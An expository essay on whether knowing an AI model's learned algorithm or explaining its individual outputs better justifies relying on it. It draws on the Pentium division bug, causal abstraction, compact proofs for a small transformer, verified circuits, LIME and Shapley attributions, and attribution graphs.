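# Understanding a model's learned algorithm versus explaining its single outputs as grounds for relying on it

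## Relying on a model's output for an input no one has checked

People often rely on an AI model's output, meaning that they act on it without checking it independently. Two kinds of understanding can support this reliance. A general account describes the algorithm that the model uses over a whole class of inputs. A single-output explanation describes what produced the model's output on one particular input. Pratesi and Guidotti, in *Global vs Local Explanations*, illustrate the difference with a program that recommends whether to play tennis. The general account is a full decision tree, which starts with the weather, then considers the humidity if the day is sunny, and so on down every branch. The single-output explanation is that the program recommended playing on one particular day because it was sunny and the humidity was normal.

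Suppose a model answered 9,990 of 10,000 test inputs correctly. Its developers drew the test inputs from the same source as the training examples, so the score is a fair estimate of how often the model errs on further inputs from that source. A user now gives the model an input unlike any in the test set and has to decide whether to rely on the output, which no one has checked. The score doesn't estimate how often the model errs on this new kind of input. Even for familiar inputs, it doesn't show which answers will be wrong.

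### What is inside a trained network

Most current AI models are neural networks. A network is a calculation made up of many small units. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each by a stored number called a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. The result is the unit's activation. The weights stay the same for every input, but the activations change. Engineers arrange the units in layers, and each layer works on the activations of the layer before it. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, takes a sequence, such as the words of a text or the moves of a game, and holds a set of activations for each position in it. At each position, every layer brings in information from other positions and then processes the result.

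A training program sets the network's weights by running the network on many examples and adjusting the weights a little at a time to reduce the errors. The training distribution is the population from which those examples come, with each kind of input at its own frequency. A novel input is one unlike those that people used to train, test or study the model. Training only pushes the network towards right outputs on the training distribution, and many different algorithms can produce those outputs, so knowing how the training worked is not enough to determine which algorithm the network learned. A complete record of the network's arithmetic is not enough either. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, points out that one could trace every unit's response to a new image and still not understand why the network classified it correctly.

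Researchers therefore need ways to infer a model's algorithm from its activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a particular fact from the activations. For example, a probe for Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, might be trained to predict what a given square of the board holds. A successful probe is evidence that the activations contain this information, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers intervene by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes as their account of the algorithm predicts. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that, according to a proposed account, carries out a given task.

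### Two arguments for reliance

Someone who has a general account can argue as follows.

1. For every input in a domain D, the model computes its output by algorithm A.
2. A is sound on D: it never gives an invalid output on a valid input in D.
3. This input lies in D.
4. So the output is right.

"Right" here means valid by the rules of the task. A sound predictor of chess moves never outputs an illegal move, though it may output a bad one. The argument is deductive, so its conclusion can be false only if one of its three premises is. The claim that the model computes by A is false if the network does something else, or if it uses A only on the inputs that researchers happened to study. Many accounts are weak on this premise from the start because, as Pratesi and Guidotti describe, the usual way to get one is to train a simple model to mimic the opaque one. The claim that A is sound is false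 if A has gaps. This premise is the easiest to check, at least when someone has written A down precisely enough for a proof. The claim that the input lies in D is most doubtful when the input is novel. If D amounts to "inputs like the ones we looked at", a novel input falls outside it by definition.

Someone who has a single-output explanation argues differently.

1. Factors F produced this output.
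2. F are good reasons for this output.
3. So the output is right.

The argument is attractive because it needs no claim about any other input. Its first premise fails when the explanation is not faithful, meaning that it does not describe the computation the model really performs. The second premise depends on a standard for good reasons that comes from outside the explanation, usually from the user's own knowledge of the subject, which may be most limited where the input is new. Even when both premises are true, the conclusion may not follow. Creel discusses a medical system that diagnoses flu and gives a feature attribution, a short list of the features that counted most: sneezing, headache, no fatigue. Those may be the real factors, and a doctor may find them sensible, but the patient may still have a cold. To rule this out, one would have to add that these factors guarantee flu wherever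 they occur together, which is a general claim with its own domain.

### The Pentium division fault

A case from 1994 illustrates both arguments with a machine that people now understand completely. Thomas Nicely, a number theorist, noticed that Intel's new Pentium processor sometimes divided wrongly. The best-known example is 4,195,835 / 3,145,727. The correct quotient is 1.33382045 to nine significant digits, but the Pentium returned 1.33373907, which is wrong from the fifth digit onward.

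The chip used a method called SRT division, after its three inventors. It is long division in base 4, except that the digits of the quotient come from the set −2, −1, 0, 1, 2. Let p be the dividend and d the divisor, both scaled to lie between 1 and 2. The division starts with p₀ = p. At each step the chip picks a digit qₖ and computes the next remainder:

pₖ₊₁ = 4(pₖ − qₖd)

The quotient is then q₀ + q₁/4 + q₂/16 and so on. Edelman's *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug* (1997) gives a short proof that this works. If the remainder pₖ is at most (8/3)d in size, at least one of the five digits brings pₖ − qₖd to within (2/3)d of zero. Multiplying that by 4 gives the next remainder, which is therefore also at most (8/3)d in size. After k steps, the missing part of the quotient is pₖ/d divided by 4ᵏ, which shrinks towards zero.

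For some remainders, either of two digits would work, so the chip can choose one quickly by rounding the remainder and the divisor and looking the pair up in a table. But if the table supplies a digit that is not allowed, Edelman notes, later steps cannot correct the error.

Shirriff (2024), in *Intel's $475 million error*, read the table's 2,048 entries off the chip under a microscope and found 16 missing, with 0 stored in their place. Intel had blamed a script that dropped five entries, but Shirriff traces the gap to a mathematical mistake about where one region of the table should end. Eleven of the missing entries are harmless. The other five should hold a 2, and about one random division in 9 billion uses one of them.

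Coe works through the division 4,195,835 / 3,145,727 in full in *Inside the Pentium FDIV Bug* (1995). The first eight quotient digits are 1, then −1 six times, then 2. At the ninth step, the scaled divisor is about 1.5 and the remainder is about 3.94, just inside its limit of 4. The correct digit is 2, which would make the next remainder about 3.77. The table returned 0 instead, which made the next remainder about 15.8, roughly four times the limit.

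A user who knew only the textbook form of the method would have had a proof that SRT division is correct, and she would have concluded that the chip was right. The proof is valid, but she would have wrongly assumed that the chip followed the textbook method exactly, when its table was missing entries.

A user who also knew the table could have said which divisors were safe. Coe and the mathematician Peter Tang proved that a division can reach a missing entry only if the divisor's first four binary places after the point form one of five patterns and the next six are all ones. Edelman proved this again by another route. If binary digits are evenly spread, about one divisor in 200 is at risk. The general argument holds for all the others, including in divisions that nobody has tried. Coe and several colleagues, working with Intel, used this result to build a software repair. The program checks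 whether the divisor is at risk and, if it is, multiplies both numbers by 15/16 before dividing, so that the quotient stays the same but the divisor is no longer at risk.

Coe's work on the fault is good evidence that a general account can predict failures on new inputs. Another programmer, Andreas Kaiser, had posted 23 numbers whose reciprocals came out wrong in a run of about 25 billion. Coe inferred the division method from the pattern in those numbers, built a model of it, and used the model to predict that 4,195,835 / 3,145,727 would fail. He did not own a Pentium, so he drove to a computer shop and tried the division on one there, and it failed as predicted. His prediction was correct even though his account at the time placed the error one step too early.

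The working of a single division is more limited evidence, because it exposes the error only to a reader who knows part of the general account, the bound on the remainder. Without the bound, the ninth line looks like the others, since 0 is a permitted digit and appears in many correct divisions. A reader who knows the bound can see that the next remainder is far too large. Even a clean working is no evidence about the next division. Ventium's *The r4 SRT divider and the FDIV bug*, which documents a reconstruction of the faulty divider, includes 7,654,321 / 3,145,727 among its checks. This division has the same at-risk divisor and uses a table with the same holes, but its answer is correct because it never reads one of them.

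### Transparency of the algorithm and of the run

Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm that the whole program carries out. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code realizes that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, with the actual hardware and input data. She argues that a person can have any one of these without the others. For example, anyone might be able to follow a run in which the input immediately triggers an error message, even if no one understands the rest of the program. She compares understanding individual predictions with understanding the whole model and writes that "one cannot stand in for the other".

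The Pentium's method was in the open literature, so an expert could have had functional transparency. Outsiders did not know how the chip implemented the method, and that knowledge is close to Creel's structural transparency, with silicon in place of code. Coe's nine lines of working give run transparency. Creel's categories do not match the two arguments exactly, however. She counts the list of flu symptoms as a limited form of functional transparency because it gives the logic relevant to one decision. She also says that the original system does not decide in the way the list implies, which casts doubt on whether the explanation is faithful.

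### Track record as a ground for reliance

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, argue that a person can be justified in believing a computation's result without being able to follow the computation. Their view, called computational reliabilism, is that the belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. No human could survey every step of a large simulation, so they look for evidence of reliability outside it. They name four sources: checks of the program against its mathematics and against measurements, agreement between differently built models, the history of earlier successes and failures, and expert judgment. Durán's *Beyond Transparency* extends the view from simulations to algorithms in general. The view fits the Pentium case rather well. Shirriff concludes that apparently only Nicely ever noticed the fault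 in actual use, so people who trusted the chip because of its record were almost always right to do so.

The view helps least with novel inputs, because past reliability carries over only to similar situations. Durán and Formanek themselves warn against moving a method with a good history into a completely different domain. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, cites guidance software that had worked on the Ariane 4 rocket. On the first Ariane 5 flight, the horizontal velocity produced a number too large for the space the software allotted to it, and the rocket was lost about 37 seconds after launch. Durán proposes making the judgment of reliability conditional on circumstances and revising it as they change. Someone must then decide which circumstances matter, and the record alone is a poor guide to that. A tester who ran a billion random divisions on a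 faulty Pentium would have had about a nine-in-ten chance of seeing no error. The chip got 4,195,835 / 3,145,727 wrong, although to its users this looked like any of the divisions it had always got right. The error depended on a run of ones in the divisor's binary form and the particular remainders that followed, which matter only because of how the chip divides.

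## The case for understanding the learned algorithm

A billion random divisions would probably not have exposed the Pentium's fault, but Coe's model of how the chip divides led him to a failing division that he had never tried. People who want a general account of an AI model want to be able to find its failures in the same way. Test scores and explanations of single outputs describe cases that someone has already run, while a description of the algorithm also covers untried inputs, whether or not they resemble the old ones.

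Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, borrow two terms from the philosophy of science. An explanation's accuracy is how well it fits the data its makers had. Its fruitfulness is how well it predicts data they did not have, written as P(x | E), the probability that explanation E assigns to later data x. Fruitfulness is the one that matters when deciding whether to rely on a model for a novel input. An account of the learned algorithm is a dependable source of such predictions only if the model really computes that way, so its defenders have to explain what it means for a mass of weights to carry out an algorithm.

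### What it takes for a network to implement an algorithm

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, answer with a definition built on interventions. Their example is a task that psychologists use with young children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the relation within the first pair (same or different) matches the relation within the second. The correct answer is "yes" for two diamonds beside two smiling faces, and also for two unlike shapes beside two unlike faces. A natural algorithm computes whether the first two objects are the same (B₁), then whether the second two are the same (B₂), and answers "yes" if B₁ and B₂ agree.

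They also give a small network, with weights chosen by hand, that carries out this algorithm on four inputs x₁ to x₄. Two units in its first layer compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). Both are zero if x₁ equals x₂, and otherwise one is positive. Together they therefore stand for B₁, where equal activations mean "same" and unequal ones mean "different". Two more units stand for B₂ in the same way, and the output unit is zero when the answer is "yes".

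The definition requires the algorithm to match the network under intervention as well as on ordinary runs, because a match on ordinary runs, like a successful probe, is not enough. For example, in the input (1, 1, 0, 1), the first pair is the same and the second differs, so the answer is "no". Overwriting the two units for the first pair with the values they would have if x₁ were 1 and x₂ were 0 corresponds to setting B₁ to "different" in the algorithm. Both pairs then count as different, so the algorithm's answer flips to "yes", and the network's output flips too.

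In general, let L be the network and H the algorithm. A map τ translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables, and a map ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. For every intervention i that ω covers, the two must satisfy

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

where Run(Lᵢ) is the result of running the network with intervention i in place. In words, intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm. When this holds, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

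Trained networks seldom store one variable in one distinct group of units. In earlier work on a network trained for the same-or-different task, Geiger and others could not match B₁ and B₂ directly to sets of units. They found the match after rotating a layer's activations, which expresses the same numbers along new axes. Geiger and colleagues therefore allow a change of axes before matching begins.

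This allowance causes trouble if it has no limit. Sutter and others proved that if any mapping is allowed, however complicated, then under mild conditions every large enough network that solves a task implements every algorithm that solves it. An account that rests on such a mapping satisfies the definition but is useless for prediction. Geiger and colleagues accept this result but distinguish implementing an algorithm from explaining behaviour by it. They argue that an implementation guides prediction on unobserved inputs when the mapping picks out parts that the system itself uses. Suppose a child has mastered the task with shapes and faces and now sees a pair of arrows. If she registers "same direction" in the state that used to register "same expression", the rest of the algorithm runs as before, and an observer can predict her answer. They also cite Huang and others, who located the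 variables that a language model uses for a task and found that these helped to predict its answers on altered versions of the task. For a model that judges whether a price lies between two numbers, an altered version might give the price in another currency.

We can rely on the claim that a model computes by algorithm A only to the extent that the mapping between the model and the algorithm holds on inputs not used to find it. Researchers often find the mapping by training on a narrow set of inputs, and Geiger and colleagues warn that it may hold only for those inputs. Some circuits in language models change with the prompt, which gives this warning some support.

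### The thesis that only an exact mechanism generalises

In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if its computation on the new input is structurally equivalent to the mechanism that generated the data. Structural equivalence means that the parts and operations of the model's representation map onto those of the mechanism, and that this mapping preserves the mechanism's relations on every admissible input. The model and the mechanism then agree by construction, whereas a function merely fitted to the data is constrained by the mechanism only where there were data.

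Their clearest demonstration uses networks of ReLU units, each of which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. With one input and one output, such a network computes a function made of straight segments. When trained on f(x) = x² for x between −3 and 3, it fits the curve closely in that range. Beyond 3, where it had no training data, it continues along its last segment, roughly the line 6x − 9. At x = 6 this line gives 27 instead of 36, and the error keeps growing. The same kind of network trained on |x| extrapolates with almost no error at any distance, because |x| consists of two straight segments. A general lack of data or computing power would have harmed both cases, so it doesn't explain the failure on x². The data must also determine which function is the right one. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but it cannot continue the pattern after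 training on three of them.

Even when only part of a model's computation is exact, understanding the algorithm can show which unfamiliar inputs the model will handle well. Rocha and colleagues trained a set of networks on a quantity that depends only on the distance r from the origin. Each model first computes r exactly from the coordinates and then passes it to a fitted network. At angles absent from training, the error was 0.046, about the same as on familiar inputs. At distances absent from training, it rose to 4.88. Anyone who knew the design could have predicted both results, because the fitted network receives only r, which doesn't depend on the angle.

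Another experiment compares knowledge of the rule with resemblance to past inputs. The target is sin(x² + y²), the training points lie between 1 and 2.2 units from the origin, and the queries lie between 2.2 and 4. A search program that tries out formulas recovered the rule from the training points. Sine repeats every 2π, so two points have the same answer if their squared distances differ by 2π. At distance 2.8 the squared distance is 7.84, and subtracting 2π leaves about 1.56, which is inside the training range of 1 to 4.84. At distance 2.5 it is 6.25, and no multiple of 2π brings it into that range. The training data therefore determine the answer at 2.8 but not at 2.5, although 2.5 is closer to the training points.

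Altogether they determine the answers to 56.3% of the distant queries, and the recovered formula is correct on these to within rounding. An ensemble of six ordinary networks had an error of 4.43 on the same queries, although the function's values all lie between −1 and 1. A detector that flags inputs far from the training data flagged all of these queries as unanswerable, and on average they were farther from the training data than the queries that the data leave open. As with the Pentium, similarity to earlier inputs was the wrong way to judge whether an answer was safe to rely on.

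The evidence is narrower than the thesis. Rocha and colleagues claim runaway errors only for networks with unbounded numerical outputs and no normalisation, a step that keeps activations within a fixed scale. Other researchers found that networks with high-dimensional inputs tend to drift towards a constant guess, which Rocha and colleagues count as another failure to compute the mechanism. The thesis is also hard to refute, because Rocha and colleagues would not accept high accuracy on some new kind of input as a refutation. They would require a fitted system to match the mechanism exactly, without degrading, on inputs that an adversary had chosen.

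Relying on a model also doesn't require its computation to be exact. If someone relies on a model for a legal chess move, its scores can all be slightly off as long as a legal move gets the highest one. The thesis supports a conditional claim in the case for general accounts: if a model computes the true mechanism on an input, the input's distance from the training data doesn't matter. Finding out whether a given model does this requires examining its computation.

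### A network that picks the largest of four numbers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this in full for a very small transformer trained to output the largest number in a sequence of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. They trained 151 copies from different random starting weights, each on 384,000 random sequences, which is less than 2.5% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. The copies average 99.92% correct over all possible inputs, so nearly all their correct answers are on sequences they never saw in training, though these sequences come from the same population as the training examples.

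The network has a single layer with a single attention head, the part of a transformer that brings in information from other positions. The head gives each of the four numbers a score. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total to get shares of attention that add up to 1. Each number contributes a fixed amount to each of the 64 possible outputs, and the head averages these contributions, weighted by the shares. The network's answer is the output with the highest total.

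Two regularities in the weights explain most of the network's behavior. The attention score rises by about 1.236 for each step up in the number, almost regardless of the number's position or which number comes last. Since e to the power 1.236 is about 3.44, each number gets about 3.44 times as much attention as the next smaller number. Each number's contribution mostly raises the output for that same number. The network therefore attends to the largest number and copies it.

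In the sequence 7, 23, 41, 42, if 42 has a weight of 1, then 41 has a weight of 1/3.44, or about 0.29. The weight of 23 is 1/3.44 to the 19th power, less than one ten-billionth, and that of 7 is smaller still. Dividing by the total of 1.29 gives 42 about 77.5% of the attention and 41 about 22.5%. The sequence 41, 41, 41, 42 is harder because 42 gets only 53.4%, and the three copies of 41 share 46.6%. A number that gets full attention raises its own output about 21.7 points above the others on average. Based on this average, 42 leads 41 by about 12 points in the first sequence and by only about 1.5 in the second.

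The weights also show where the method fails. The contributions form a table with a row for each input number and a column for each output. Copying works for the number n if the largest entry in row n is in column n. Gross and colleagues found that, on average across the 151 copies of the model, this holds for all numbers above about 6.6, so copying is unreliable for smaller numbers. A reader of the table can therefore flag sequences whose largest number is below 7 before running any of them. There are 7⁴ = 2,401 such sequences, about one in 7,000, so a random test of a thousand sequences would most likely include none.

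Most of the errors lie outside this region. A network with 99.92% accuracy gets about 13,000 sequences wrong, and the region would hold less than a fifth of them even if every answer there were wrong. Near ties such as 41, 41, 41, 42 are a likely source of others. The short description, "attend to the largest and copy it", doesn't account for these errors because it omits the small irregularities that decide close cases.

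### From an account to a proof

A plausible explanation of a learned algorithm can still be wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite a case where two research teams studied the same algorithmic task and gave explanations that both looked valid but contradicted each other. They regard compact proofs, which Gross and colleagues introduced, as a promising way to assess such explanations.

A compact proof here consists of a calculation on the network's weights and a mathematical argument that, for any network of this design, the result cannexceed the network's true accuracy. The proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation, and knowing the learned algorithm allows a shorter calculation. Gross and colleagues built 102 variants of the proof, which fall between testing every input and guaranteeing nothing.

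| Proof | What it takes from the account | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing: it runs every sequence | 0.9992 | about 2⁴⁷ |
| Cubic | Attention and copying are separate steps | 0.953 | about 2²⁵ |
| Sub-cubic | Attention depends mainly on a number's size | 0.702 | about 2²¹ |
| Sub-cubic, with further simplification | Only the main pattern in the attention scores and in the last number's direct effect matters | 0.610 | about 2²¹ |

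The cubic proof relies on the head taking a weighted average, which cannot be worse than the worst of the values averaged. It is therefore enough to check "pure" sequences, which contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other. For 7, 23, 41, 42, the checks cover sequences that end in 42 and otherwise contain only 42 and one of the smaller numbers, such as 41, 41, 41, 42 or 23, 23, 42, 42. If the network passes them all, it must also be right on the original. The number of cases now scales with 64³ instead of 64⁴, and the calculation takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force. One drawback is that the proof always assumes the least favourable order of the numbers.

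The reduction in computation matters most where brute force is impossible. Gross and colleagues also trained networks to pick the largest of twenty numbers. Checking every sequence would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which no computer could perform. The cubic proof took under two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4%. This strongly supports treating a general account of the learned algorithm as grounds for relying on a model, because the guarantee covers a space of inputs too large for tests to sample more than a tiny fraction.

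The sub-cubic proofs use more of the account of the algorithm but guarantee lower accuracy. They treat all numbers far enough below the largest as one group, and they count the network as wrong when the second-largest number is too close to the largest. The best of these proofs guarantees about 70% accuracy on average. Some variants also replace the full table of attention scores with its dominant pattern, a steady rise with the size of the number, and treat the remainder as noise. The best of these variants guarantees about 68% on average, and some guarantee less than 30%. The network itself gets 99.92% right, so nearly all of the shortfall comes from possible errors that the proofs cannot rule out.

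The noise in the attention scores shows how this last simplification can weaken a proof so much. In the network that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, this noise is a product of four matrices with no visible structure. Multiplying them out shows that the noise changes the difference between any two numbers' scores by less than 1.85 points. Increasing a number by one adds about 7 points to its score, so the noise is too weak to put two neighbouring numbers in the wrong order. But multiplying out the matrices takes a lot of computation, which a short proof is meant to avoid.

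Without that work, the prover knows only that the matrices can stretch a vector by factors of at most about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4. In practice they mostly stretch in different directions, so much of the effect is lost from one matrix to the next. But the prover hasn't ruled out the case in which the directions line up and every matrix stretches the vector as much as it can. The proof has to cover that case, so the factors multiply to about 30, and the possible change in a score difference comes to about 43 points, or six steps. A method of measuring the matrices that takes less computation allows a change of 2,732 points, which makes the guarantee worthless because the scores of 0 and 63 are only about 440 points apart. Gross and colleagues reduced the figure to about 5.7 with a sharper method. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why random errors don't add up, which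 would make the problem worse with more layers.

A smaller leftover part also means a better description. Proofs of the same kind that rely on the dominant pattern tend to give higher guarantees for copies of the network in which that pattern captures more of the attention scores. At least in this family of models, a more faithful description therefore gives a better guarantee for the same amount of work.

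A guaranteed average accuracy of 0.953 allows for almost 790,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million sequences, and a user cannot tell from it whether the network is wrong on hers. The calculation behind the figure is more informative. It sorts the sequences into groups, checks the worst case for each group and counts the group only if the worst case passes. A user whose sequence is in a passing group therefore has a guarantee that the network is right on it. Gross and colleagues point out that this division also lets them bound accuracy on any mix of valid inputs, even one chosen by an adversary. If the user's group did not pass, she has learned little, because the network is right on about 98% of the sequences that the cubic proof leaves uncertified.

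The proofs also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, although computers round numbers. Gross and colleagues leave this problem to later work and expect existing techniques to solve it. They also leave open whether the approach can work on much larger models, which they think depends on whether anyone can understand such models well enough. They took a modest next step by applying it to a one-layer transformer with an added layer of ReLU units, trained on modular addition, where sums wrap around like the hours on a clock.

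### Circuits with guarantees over a region of inputs

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) obtain guarantees for larger networks, but without describing an algorithm. They look for a circuit that reproduces the whole network's output, and they prove that it does so throughout a stated region of inputs.

The usual way to find a circuit is to remove parts of the network, hold their activations at fixed values such as zero, and check on sample inputs that the output hardly changes. This shows agreement at the sampled points only. Hadad and colleagues define an input-robust circuit by a stricter condition. Let f_G be the full network and f_C the circuit with everything outside it held fixed. Let Z be a region made up of all inputs within a small distance ε of some chosen examples. The circuit is input-robust if

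‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in Z

where δ is the largest difference in output that the user will tolerate. Since Z contains infinitely many inputs, no amount of sampling can establish the condition.

Programs called neural network verifiers can prove that a circuit is input-robust, meaning that its outputs differ from the full network's by no more than δ for every input in Z, but they normally take one network at a time. A verifier receives a network, a set of allowed inputs and a description of forbidden outputs, and determines whether any allowed input leads to a forbidden output. Hadad and colleagues therefore combine a copy of the circuit and the full network into one network with a shared input layer and two sets of outputs. They forbid the two sets from differing by more than δ and have the verifier check every input in Z. To find a circuit, they start from the full network and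 try removing one part at a time, keeping each removal only if the verifier can still prove that what remains is input-robust.

They compared this search with a sampling-based version of the same procedure on image classifiers and similar vision models that are standard in verification research. The circuits consisted of single neurons for the handwritten digits and convolutional filters, which detect small local patterns, for the other images. The table gives the share of sampling-based circuits that stayed within the tolerance over the whole region, and the average time and circuit size for each method.

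| Images | Sampled circuits that held | Time: sampled / proved | Parts: sampled / proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 46.5% | 0.23 s / 2,971 s | 16.5 / 19.2 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 0.31 s / 612 s | 12.6 / 15.8 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 0.11 s / 991 s | 28.9 / 29.6 |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 9.5% | 0.01 s / 180 s | 5.8 / 6.8 |

All the proved circuits held, as their proofs guarantee. They were only slightly larger than the sampled ones but took thousands of times longer to find. The low figures for sampling are a problem for ordinary circuit research, because the sampled circuits failed on inputs very close to the ones that had seemed to confirm them. Hadad and colleagues got a similar result when they held the input constant and let the parts outside the circuit take any values they could reach within a region. Between 33% and 63% of the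 circuits found with fixed values passed that test.

These proofs certify that the circuit agrees with the model, not that the model is right. If a classifier labels a smudged 7 as a 1, an input-robust circuit will do the same, and the certificate will still be valid. It supports only the claim that these parts account for the output, within tolerance, everywhere in Z. Z is also small, so a new photograph of a traffic sign will normally lie outside all the neighbourhoods that the proof covers. Hadad and colleagues also acknowledge that current verifiers cannot handle state-of-the-art models.

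Even a perfect match between a circuit and a model doesn't establish which algorithm the model uses. Hadad and colleagues give a toy network with two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six nodes. It combines the nodes by exclusive-or, an operation that gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The first node computes x₂, the second and third both compute x₁, the fourth and fifth both compute x₁ exclusive-or x₂, and the sixth is always 0. The duplicates cancel, so the network outputs x₂. The first node alone is a circuit that matches the network on every input. The second and fourth nodes together form another, which combines x₁ with x₁ exclusive-or x₂ to give x₂. Only this second circuit uses x₁, which is an input to both of its nodes. Where both circuits are certified, a user can predict the output equally well from either. In a real network, where the certificate covers only Z, two such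 circuits may give different predictions outside Z, and the certificate provides no reason to prefer one of them.

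## The case for explaining each output

The network that picks the largest of four numbers has a single attention head, and even the most detailed account of it left errors unexplained. The case for explaining single outputs starts from the fact that people rely on large language models every day, though no one has a comparable account of one.

People rely on a model one output at a time. A doctor has to decide whether to act on the model's diagnosis of one patient, and a guarantee about other patients helps her only if it also covers this one. Researchers can already explain a single diagnosis from a model too large for anyone to describe completely. They can do so even for a novel input, because their methods start from the model and that input.

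Such an explanation is also about what the model did on that particular input. If the network switches to a different computation on a new input, someone who examines that computation has at least a chance of noticing. Someone reading the faulty Pentium division had the same chance if she knew the limit on the remainder.

How much of this advantage a user really gets depends on what the explanation contains.

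### Scores for the parts of an input

Feature attribution scores each part of an input by its contribution to one output. The most widely used methods run the model on altered versions of the input and record how the output changes, without examining the model's internals. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced one of these methods, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), in 2016. They reasoned that even if a model's output depends on its input in a very complicated way overall, a simple weighted sum may approximate it near one input.

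LIME makes many altered copies of the input x, for example by deleting words from a text or hiding patches of an image, and runs the model f on each copy z. Each copy gets a weight π(z), which is smaller the more the copy differs from x. LIME then fits a linear formula

g(z) = b₀ + b₁z₁ + … + bₙzₙ

where zᵢ is 1 if the copy still contains part i and 0 if it doesn't. The fit minimises

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

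where Ω(g) is a penalty that keeps the number of parts in the formula small. The coefficients b₁ to bₙ are the explanation.

Suppose a model estimates the chance of flu from two symptoms, sneezing and headache, and the patient has both. The patient's own case has a weight of 1, each copy with one symptom removed has a weight of 1/2, and the copy with both removed has a weight of 1/4. With no penalty, the best linear fit, in percentage points, is −10 + 38 × sneezing + 48 × headache.

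| Symptoms | Weight | Model's output | Linear fit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sneezing and headache | 1 | 80 | 76 | 4 |
| Headache only | 1/2 | 30 | 38 | −8 |
| Sneezing only | 1/2 | 20 | 28 | −8 |
| Neither | 1/4 | 6 | −10 | 16 |

LIME's explanation attributes 48 points to the headache and 38 to the sneezing. The fit is closest for the patient herself and worst for someone with neither symptom, who gets an impossible chance of −10%. This error is no objection to LIME, which aims to be right only near the patient. But the scores depend on how much weight the altered copies of the patient get. If all four cases have equal weight, the headache gets 42 points and the sneezing 32. If the weights of the altered copies shrink towards zero, with the weight of the most altered copy shrinking fastest, the scores approach 60 for the headache and 50 for the sneezing. The scores vary because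 the symptoms interact. Sneezing adds 50 points for a patient with a headache but only 14 for a patient without one.

The Shapley value deals with interactions by a fixed rule. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its members, and Lundberg and Lee popularised it for explaining models in 2017. Let v(S) be the model's output when it has only the parts in the set S, with some neutral or average value in place of the rest. The score of part i is

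φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where n is the number of parts and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out part i. In words, one adds the parts one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that part i makes when its turn comes. The fraction in the formula is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i.

Two symptoms can be added in two orders. If sneezing comes first, it raises the chance from 6% to 20%, a change of 14 points, and headache then adds 60. If headache comes first, it adds 24 points, and sneezing then adds 50. Averaging over the two orders gives sneezing a score of (14 + 50)/2 = 32 and headache a score of (60 + 24)/2 = 42. The scores add up to 74 points, the difference between this patient's 80% and the 6% for someone with neither symptom.

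Shapley proved that this is the only rule with all four of these properties: the scores add up to the total, parts that always make the same difference get the same score, a part that never makes a difference gets zero, and when two games are added together, each part's score is the sum of its scores in the two games. Calculating exact scores for 30 parts means considering more than a billion sets, so software usually estimates the scores from a sample of the sets.

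Either method can give a user a reason to reject an output. If the highest score on a chest X-ray goes to the hospital's label in the corner, the doctor should ignore the diagnosis. The scores contain much less information about how the model works. A second model could start at 6% and always add 32 points for sneezing and 42 for a headache. It would give this patient the same 80% with the same Shapley scores, so someone who has only the scores couldn't tell it from the first model, even though it gives a patient who only sneezes 38% and the first model gives 20%.

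### Tracing the computation on one prompt

Attribution graphs describe the steps a model takes between input and output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed them in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) and applied them to an 18-layer test model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's language models. Each graph explains one output token (a word or piece of a word) on one prompt.

Single units in a language model often respond to a mixture of unrelated things, so a graph of units would be hard to read. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's multi-layer perceptrons, the parts of a transformer that process information within one position. The transcoder's units are called features, although they are internal to the network, not parts of the input. Training also penalises the transcoder for having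 many features active at once. Many of the resulting features correspond to something recognisable, such as the word "digital" or the upcoming name of a sport. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features.

Replacing the perceptrons with the transcoder gives a replacement model, which by itself is a rough copy of the original. The best one for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original in about half of the test cases, which excluded tokens that the original predicted easily. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected version for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns (how much each position draws on each of the others) and freeze them. They also measure how far the transcoder's output is from the perceptron's at each layer and position, and add the difference back in.

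The corrected version exactly reproduces the original model's output on that prompt. This match is weaker evidence than it may seem, because adding back the errors would make even a poor transcoder match. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the two models may still reach the output by different mechanisms, and use interventions to test for this.

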